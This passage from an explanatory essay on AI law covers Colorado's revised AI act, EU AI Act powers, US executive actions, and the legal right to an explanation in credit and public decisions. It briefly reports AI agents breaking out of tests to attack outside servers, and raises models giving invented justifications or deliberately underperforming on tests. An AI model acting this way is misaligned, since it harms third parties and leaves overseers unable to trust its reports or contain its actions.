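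Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious. It would have required developers and deployers (the companies that use their systems) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of each high-risk system every year. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state repealed the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements. It mostly requires transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

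The change made the law easier to follow and less demanding. Courts know roughly what "reasonable care" means in cases about cars or surgery, but the deployer of an opaque model may not know what it would involve. A landlord can tell whether it sent a notice that software was used, but the notice does not make the score more accurate.

Colorado's new law also applies only when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers could judge for themselves whether a similar phrase covered them, which left inspectors with very few audits to read. Colorado's attorney general could face the same difficulty. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the state in court, which could delay the law's start.

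### Liability and bans

A legislature can also make companies liable for the damage an AI system causes, without regulating the model itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which may be impossible with a neural network. So the directive lets a court presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company, which chose the model and is best able to investigate it, then has to rebut the presumption.

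The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost an apartment or a loan because of a bad score. Liability also works only if the victim knows there was a mistake and the company can afford to pay for the harm, so it is a weak protection against very large disasters and against small harms that nobody notices.

A legislature can ban a system without assessing how well it works. Since February 2025 the AI Act has forbidden, among other things, systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can establish what an employer bought the software for without knowing how it reads faces. The Omnibus added more prohibited categories, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

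A ban on using AI for a particular purpose is less effective against general-purpose models. A manager could ask an ordinary chatbot which staff looked unhappy in a video call, and an inspector would find no product built for that purpose. A ban on an ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, requires a test for that ability, so it faces all the difficulties of testing.

### The EU's powers over the largest models

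Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a date that the Omnibus did not change, as ComplexDiscovery noted in June.

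The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model altogether. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, these powers give the office much better access than most auditors get.

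The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

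The Act may not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests and it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also obliges developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development, which suggests that at least some events during development are covered. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial for gathering data outside a laboratory, and neither company meant to run one. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

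That last theory shows how the Act can apply to systems that regulators cannot inspect. The Commission would ask what the company had expected, how it had separated the test from the internet, and who was watching. It could find the answers in emails and network settings, without having to establish why an agent attacked a stranger's server. If the companies' lawyers are right about research, however, the EU has regulated the finished product but not the stage at which the most serious known incidents took place.

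### The American framework

The United States has no comparable statute. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most important federal rules so far have come from the president.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets a threshold based on what a model can do. It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Lawfare. The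 order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing.

Hacking ability is a much more direct measure of the danger than a count of operations. But the public can check the arithmetic of a compute threshold, while the order's benchmarks might never become public, as the law firm Paul, Weiss warned.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. In a confidential letter, it told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic removed the models for everyone, then restored them on 1 July. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national.

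The deeper legal question is whether answering a prompt "exports" a model. Fable's users never see its weights or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, through distillation. But the export rules' clause on releases to foreigners inside the United States already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of software, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

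On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Center has long opposed the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reached much the same view. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

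An outsider can't easily judge who is right, because the framework is secret. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, could not establish which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

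Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on them and hackers might learn something from them. But neither risk is a reason to keep the public from knowing which developers the framework covers, what they agree to or which law permits it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests asking whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could tell what is covered, and at present most of them could not.

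The federal government may also override state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 seeks to discourage these laws and asks for federal legislation to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order can't repeal a state statute by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state laws since then (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A draft bill from one Republican and one Democrat would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but Congress had enacted no such override by early December. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, although the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

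### Who advises Congress

Congress once had its own experts for questions like these. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.

In 1983 one of the office's reports reviewed the research on polygraphs, or lie detectors, which many employers used to screen staff. The people tested could not inspect how the machine reached its results. In the field studies the office examined, the tests classed truthful people as deceptive about 19% of the time on average, and it concluded that research had not established that polygraphs worked for screening. If 100 of a company's 10,000 employees stole, a test with that error rate would wrongly classify almost 1,900 honest employees as deceptive. Congress needed to know how often the machine was wrong, but not what it measured in the body, to regulate its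 use. In 1988 it barred most private employers from using lie detectors.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending, including Congress's own. Critics had complained that the office's reports took too long and often arrived after the decision. That objection was fair, and it would be stronger now, when a model can be out of date within months. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it just by funding it. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget did not include the money.

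The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress and summarises what others have found. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019 and publishes its own assessments. Neither body tests new AI models before a vote.

Members of Congress rely heavily on AI companies for information about their models. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate in May 2023, he recommended a new agency to license the most capable models, and a senator asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Company witnesses often do know most about their models, and lying to Congress is a crime. But they also choose what to emphasise, and members who lack expertise don't know what to ask next. Sometimes the witnesses don't have all the facts themselves. An honest Anthropic executive testifying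 on 1 August 2026 would have described three break-ins, because nobody at the company had yet found the fourth.

### Delegating to an agency

Legislatures usually delegate the work to an agency, which can hire specialists, sign confidentiality agreements and change its tests without waiting for a vote. If Congress wrote today's best test into a statute, developers would still have to use it long after their models had learned to recognise it. New York took this approach in the RAISE Act, which gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The James Madison Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the center test models before release since 2024, and argues that the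 government can get what it needs without forcing companies to cooperate.

One objection to relying on an agency is that legislators who couldn't assess the model now can't assess the agency's assessment. The NSA's role in the June order is an extreme case because, as Just Security notes, the NSA can designate models by a secret procedure. Expertise alone doesn't solve this problem. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testers to stop publishing their findings on leading models. If those reports are accurate, Congress lost a source of information even though the government kept its experts.

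Still, an agency is much easier to oversee than a neural network. It has a budget, staff who can testify and a record of decisions. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order already provides the basic structure of a workable system, but should have made participation compulsory. A statute could make it compulsory and also require the agency to report how many models it examined, what access it had and how often it asked for changes. Legislators with security clearance could read the parts of the report that have to stay secret.

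Legislators could also test the agency's work. New York's Comptroller rechecked the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, and the state auditors did not have to understand any hiring algorithm. For frontier models, the GAO could pay a contractor to train ten models with hidden faults and give them to the agency's examiners along with real models. Members of Congress could understand the results. If the examiners missed all ten, Congress could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 26% of such faults. The faults in a real model may be harder to find than planted ones, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

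## What a legal right to an explanation requires

A legislature can also give people a right to ask about decisions that affect them. The EU did this in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions where a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. A law can also authorise such decisions if it includes its own safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

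Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Goodman and Flaxman, who said in 2017 that it did, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who said that it did not. The GDPR uses the word "explanation" for this only in its non-binding preamble. A dispute about a phone contract eventually settled the question.

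### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic behind it. The agency went to court and pleaded trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, finding that it had broken Article 15. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had reached her score.

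The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since losing. CK sued again, and this time Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (her date of birth, address and sex, for instance), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

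There was good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK, including a score, showed her credit standing as very good, but the refusal was based on a profile in which she was classed as unable to afford €10 a month.

### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15 required. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU answered that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not doing so.

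Handing over the algorithm or describing every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A landlord using the nine-number tenant network would therefore not comply by printing the weights and the arithmetic. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU did not call it that. The academic blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (recent-ecl, 2025) presents such a statement as part of the duty, but the CJEU said only that a court could find it sufficient.

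The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. A counterfactual can meet that requirement fairly easily, because the company produces it by rerunning the real model. LIME is harder to defend, because it describes a simpler model that approximates the real one only near the case being explained. SHAP uses the real model's outputs, but two lenders with different rules can get the same SHAP shares. The CJEU did not discuss any of these methods, so national courts will have to decide whether they comply.

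The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list either. CK can demand the data about herself, and the agency must explain why its two assessments of her differed. But if a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would put a trade secret at risk.

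This procedure may prove to be the most useful part of the judgment, because an applicant can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is true. A court with the formula and a few hundred other people's scores can recalculate the scores, though it would need an expert, as the Vienna court did.

### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU had already ruled on credit scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that buys it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it only sold a score and made no decision, and the operator would have owed CK an explanation of a formula it had never seen. Under the court's reasoning, a tenant in Mary Louis's position could have demanded an explanation from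 the screening company as well as the landlord.

The SCHUFA case concerned a €5,000 loan that TeamBank refused in July 2018. SCHUFA had given the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's files contained no missed payments. The case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in late 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, but according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the judges found that the bank relied on it enough, partly because TeamBank had developed a special scoring model for this type of loan.

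The Wiesbaden ruling gives the most detailed account so far of what an agency must disclose. SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, explain why they predict repayment, and rank them by their influence on the applicant's score. It must also describe how changes in the data would have altered the score, disclose whether the applicant's neighbourhood affected it, and explain why a score of 85.96% meant high risk. It may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the regional data protection commissioner, who had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, must now take action against SCHUFA. By the time of the ruling, the applicant had waited more than seven years, and the losing side could still appeal.

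Courts disagree about how much detail the right covers. LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that an agency must explain how much weight each input had in the score, and that trade secrecy does not prevent this. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court had required only the weights a model uses across all cases, before the CJEU ruled. These general weights can badly mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides one person's case.

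Austrian authorities enforced the judgment quickly. In August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against a credit agency that had denied making any automated decisions, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. In a decision that the privacy group noyb (2025) published the next month, the Austrian authority went further and found that calculating and passing on a person's score had itself violated Article 22.

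The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), then limited this right. A man had asked an agency about his score in 2021, and the lower court found that a mail-order company had looked it up in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay later if they scored badly, but the lower court had not established whether it refused him. The higher court overturned the ruling, which had favoured him, because Article 15 requires a particular automated decision that seriously affected the person, not just the possibility of one. OLG München (2025), Munich's higher regional court, similarly expects anyone seeking a general ban on such scoring to prove the facts of their own case. Requiring a particular decision is a reasonable reading of the text, but it makes the right hard to use, because a shopper who sees only that a website offers no option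 to pay later may not know that a decision was made about them.

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit applicants with good scores (Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*), and the company did not properly explain the refusals when applicants asked (Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025)).

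### Credit, high-risk systems and Article 86

The GDPR's main weakness is that its rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. A lender can ask an employee to approve each refusal and then argue that a human decided. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder, and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive mostly avoids the problem for loans. Under the directive, as Górski points out, automated processing need only be "involved" in the credit assessment. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

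Article 86 of the AI Act extends the idea to other fields, such as hiring. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It does not have to describe the procedure actually applied, so an employer might comply by disclosing that software ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top five.

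The Digital Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 86 but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For most listed uses, the right will therefore probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. Article 86 also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so Górski thinks it will not cover credit scores.

| Right | What triggers it | What the person can demand |
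|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, usually with a human and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in a credit assessment | A clear explanation, a human and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
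| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit, by a person or a machine | The specific principal reasons |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is much older and does not depend on automation. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating, and two years later added a duty to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify a rejected applicant. It must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

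The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 205 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 50 |
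| Debt | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 35 | 33 |
| Age of accounts | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 170 | 210 | 200 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on payment history (30), followed by debt (10). Compared with all applicants, they lost the most on debt (20), followed by payment history (10). A notice based on either comparison would be lawful and accurate, but an applicant who read only the first reason would try to fix their payment history in one case and their debt in the other.

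A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so lenders often calculate Shapley shares or something similar, pick the inputs that contributed most to the refusal, and convert them into standard phrases. The two hypothetical lenders had the same shares, 0.35 and 0.25, so both would send a notice listing high debt and late payments, even though their rules differ. The commentary does not require either lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short.

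The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, tried to make the notices more informative. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for its decision. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest phrase on its sample form when the real reason was something else. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how they spent money would probably have to name the behaviour instead of writing "purchasing history".

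Under new leadership, the bureau then rejected this way of making policy and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders now have less reason to expect it to enforce the stricter reading. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The duty to give specific reasons remains in the Act and in Regulation B, so an applicant can still sue over a vague notice.

The Act does not cover apartment rentals. If a landlord rejects an applicant because of a screening company's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the landlord to name the company, and the applicant can get the file and dispute mistakes in it, such as someone else's debts. But the landlord does not have to give the applicant the same statement of specific reasons.

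### An accurate notice that reveals no error

The first hypothetical lender gave applicants with both high debt and late payments a score of 0.90, above its limit of 0.60. Suppose that score was wrong because the training data contained very few people with both problems, and most of them were customers of one badly run branch. With better data the score would have been 0.60, low enough for a loan.

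The lender tells the applicant that with low debt it would have approved the loan. This explanation is true, easy to understand and close to what the CJEU suggested, and it gives her something to act on. But it does not help her discover the mistake, because a rule against lending to people with both problems sounds sensible. Finding the mistake would require comparing the model's scores with how many such people repaid, and only the lender has those records. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) makes the related point that an explanation can be faithful even when the model it describes is biased.

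Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for explanations that formally satisfy the law but do not help the customer act. In his view, engineers developed explanation methods to improve their own models, and lenders then pass the results on to people who cannot use them. He wants lenders to justify their decisions instead, by setting out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules and showing how these support the refusal. A judge does not have to describe the brain activity behind a verdict, but a judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons beyond saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

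A justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. But a model can produce a convincing case for refusing a loan even if the real reasons were different, just as Claude could describe carrying the 1 when it had done the sum another way. An invented rationale would also conflict with the CJEU's requirement to describe what the company applied. Górski's proposal would work better if the lender were held to the reasons it gave. If it writes that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, a regulator can check whether it approved anyone above that limit.

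*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. The review covers only academic research, though, and a credit agency could still write a decent explanation without that research.

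*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also doubts that a single counterfactual can justify demanding that a lender reverse its decision. It proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. With three well-chosen questions, the loan applicant could learn the rest of the lender's table. She still wouldn't know that 0.90 was wrong, but she would see that having both problems raises the score by far more than the two problems do separately, and she could ask the lender to justify that. With twenty inputs, she would need some luck or expert help to find the combination that mattered.

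### The case for the right

The best defence of the right is that it exists mainly to help people state their view and contest the decision, as the CJEU said, and was never meant to prove errors by itself. An applicant who learns that late payments counted against her can reply that they are not hers, or that she was in hospital that month.

Even a poor explanation gives people something to test. In CK's case, the agency's answer showed that it had described her as a good risk, while the operator had treated her as a bad one. Without the right to an explanation, she would have known about the refusal but not the contradiction. A consumer group that collected a thousand explanations from the same lender could find patterns that no single applicant would notice.

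The right also affects which models companies choose. If complexity is no excuse, a lender that lets a large language model decide on loans takes a serious legal risk, because nobody can yet reliably describe the procedure such a model applies. A readable formula would be safer. In April 2025, two months after the CJEU's judgment, SCHUFA announced that it would replace a system with more than 250 possible factors with a twelve-factor one, with published points that customers could add up themselves. SCHUFA had been under pressure for years, so the timing does not prove that the judgment caused the change. However, the Wiesbaden judges cited the announcement when they rejected the company's claim to secrecy.

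The new score has not ended the complaints. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), examined cases that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had fallen clearly during the switch although their finances and payment habits had not changed, and SCHUFA did not always give them a specific reason when they asked. These cases can't show how common the problem is. But a customer who can add up the twelve published numbers may still want to know why the same finances and habits now earn fewer points. To answer that, SCHUFA would have to explain how it chose the points.

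## How courts review government decisions made with algorithms

A credit agency has to explain its scores only because particular statutes require it, but public bodies have a broader duty to use their powers only for purposes and on grounds that the law allows. People harmed by a public body's decision can usually ask for judicial review, in which a court checks that the decision was lawful and adequately reasoned. The judge mainly reviews the public body's reasons and is not supposed to decide the matter afresh. A judge who knows nothing about air pollution can therefore still ask whether an agency looked at the evidence and had a sensible reason for its choice.

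### What a public body has to show

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what this means in *State Farm* (1983), after the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The car safety agency lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

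A court reviews the decision using the record, which is the material officials considered, and the reasons they gave at the time. The agency's lawyers cannot supply better reasons later. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The department said the answers were needed to enforce voting rights law, but its documents showed that its head had wanted the question before his staff looked for a reason to ask it. The Court sent the decision back to the department because the stated reason was contrived.

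European countries usually call this a duty to state reasons. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes it on the EU's own institutions, and national laws impose similar duties on national authorities. A German authority that issues a written decision must normally give the main facts and legal grounds. But the 1976 German statute lets an authority omit reasons for decisions it makes by automatic means if the circumstances do not call for them. It also lets the authority add missing reasons while the case is in court, which an American agency generally cannot do. That second rule is risky with an opaque model, because a lawyer can write a plausible reason for the result without knowing how the software produced it.

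Many American cases about algorithms rest on the constitutional guarantee of due process, because it binds states and cities as well as the federal government. If the government takes away someone's liberty or property, including a benefit they are legally entitled to, it must give them notice and a fair chance to object. How much process is fair depends on what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

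### An excluded factor

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common air pollutants at a level that protects public health. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. Suppose the EPA must choose a limit of 8, 9 or 10 units for a pollutant. It gives a language model thousands of studies and public comments, instructs it to consider only health, and adopts its recommendation of 9.

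| Step | What a court can check if an official decides | What changes if the official adopts a model's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the factors that the statute allows | The agency's reading of the law | Nothing |
| Gather the evidence | The file | The model also draws on its training data, which is not in the file |
| Weigh the evidence | Memos, drafts and, in rare cases, testimony | The weighing happens inside the network and leaves no memo |
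| Give reasons | Whether they match the file and the memos | Whether they match the file, but not whether they match the weighing |

The chain breaks at the third step because nothing connects the official's memo to the model's recommendation. The official can still write a good memo on why 9 protects health, and every study it cites may be real. But much of what people write about air pollution concerns its costs, and the model may have recommended 9 because so many industry comments called 8 unaffordable.

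The agency could test for this by running the model 100 times on the full file and 100 times with every passage about cost removed. If the model recommended 9 in 80 of the first 100 runs and 40 of the second 100, the passages about cost affected the recommendation, and the agency could not lawfully rely on it. If the figure was 80 both times, those passages were probably harmless. The test would not detect what the model had learned about costs in training, since nobody can cleanly delete a subject from a finished model.

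Arvind Salem thinks this problem is close to fatal. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, he argues that an agency that relies on a model also relies on any improper factor the model uses. He adds that agencies mostly buy their models from vendors, who control the training data, and that licence terms often keep the agency from examining this data, which may include racist remarks from social media. To show how hard such influences are to remove, he cites a program Amazon tried to build to pick the best job applicants. The program learned to mark down any CV that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers corrected for this but could not guarantee that no other bias remained, and they gave up the project.

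Salem is right about where the danger lies, but his argument would rule out almost any model. A model trained on racist remarks was not necessarily influenced by them when it made a recommendation about a pollutant. An agency can learn something about what influenced a model by testing it, even if it cannot know exactly. The burden of proof then matters a great deal. Opacity protects the agency if challengers must prove that cost affected the result, but few uses of language models will survive if the agency must prove that it did not. A workable rule would require the agency to test for the excluded factors most likely to matter and put the results in the record before it decides.

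An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments could also fail the test about ignoring an important aspect of the problem. Agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a rule can attract tens of thousands of comments. Suppose a model summarises 20,000 comments and leaves out an objection that appears in 1% of them. An official who checks the summary by reading 200 comments at random has about a 13% chance of missing the objection too. If it appears in only one comment, from a toxicologist, that chance rises to 99%. The agency would then have ignored the objection without anyone deciding to. Searching for comments that the summary does not cover would be a better check than reading a random sample.

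### Scores and budgets in American courts

So far, most American cases about government algorithms have involved fairly simple formulas that somebody could have read.

Eric Loomis faced five charges over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

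In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that he could not challenge a COMPAS risk score whose formula the developer kept as a trade secret. The court reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record listed in the report, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The sentencing judge also had independent reasons for the sentence, so the court let Wisconsin judges keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine whether someone could live safely in the community. Each report had to carry warnings that the developer would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors, that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggested it rated too many minority defendants as high risk, and that it needed constant checking.

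These protections are weak. A judge who reads that a score may be wrong does not learn by how much or in which direction, and so cannot correct for it. The rule that the score must not be decisive also depends on the judge's own account of what mattered. The judge mentioned COMPAS when sentencing Loomis and only later, when Loomis challenged the sentence, explained that it would have been the same without the score. That may well be true, but nobody could test it.

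A federal court in Texas took secrecy much more seriously the following year, in *Houston Federation of Teachers*. Houston's school district used a statistical model from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS would not show its equations or code even to the district, and the district did not check the results. The district also told teachers that it would not correct a single mistaken score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. In May 2017 the court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. It said SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop dismissing people over the scores. In a settlement that October,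 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

*Loomis* and the Houston case are hard to reconcile, because both formulas were secret and a prison sentence is a greater loss than a job. The best distinction is that the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence, while in Houston a low score alone could end a career.

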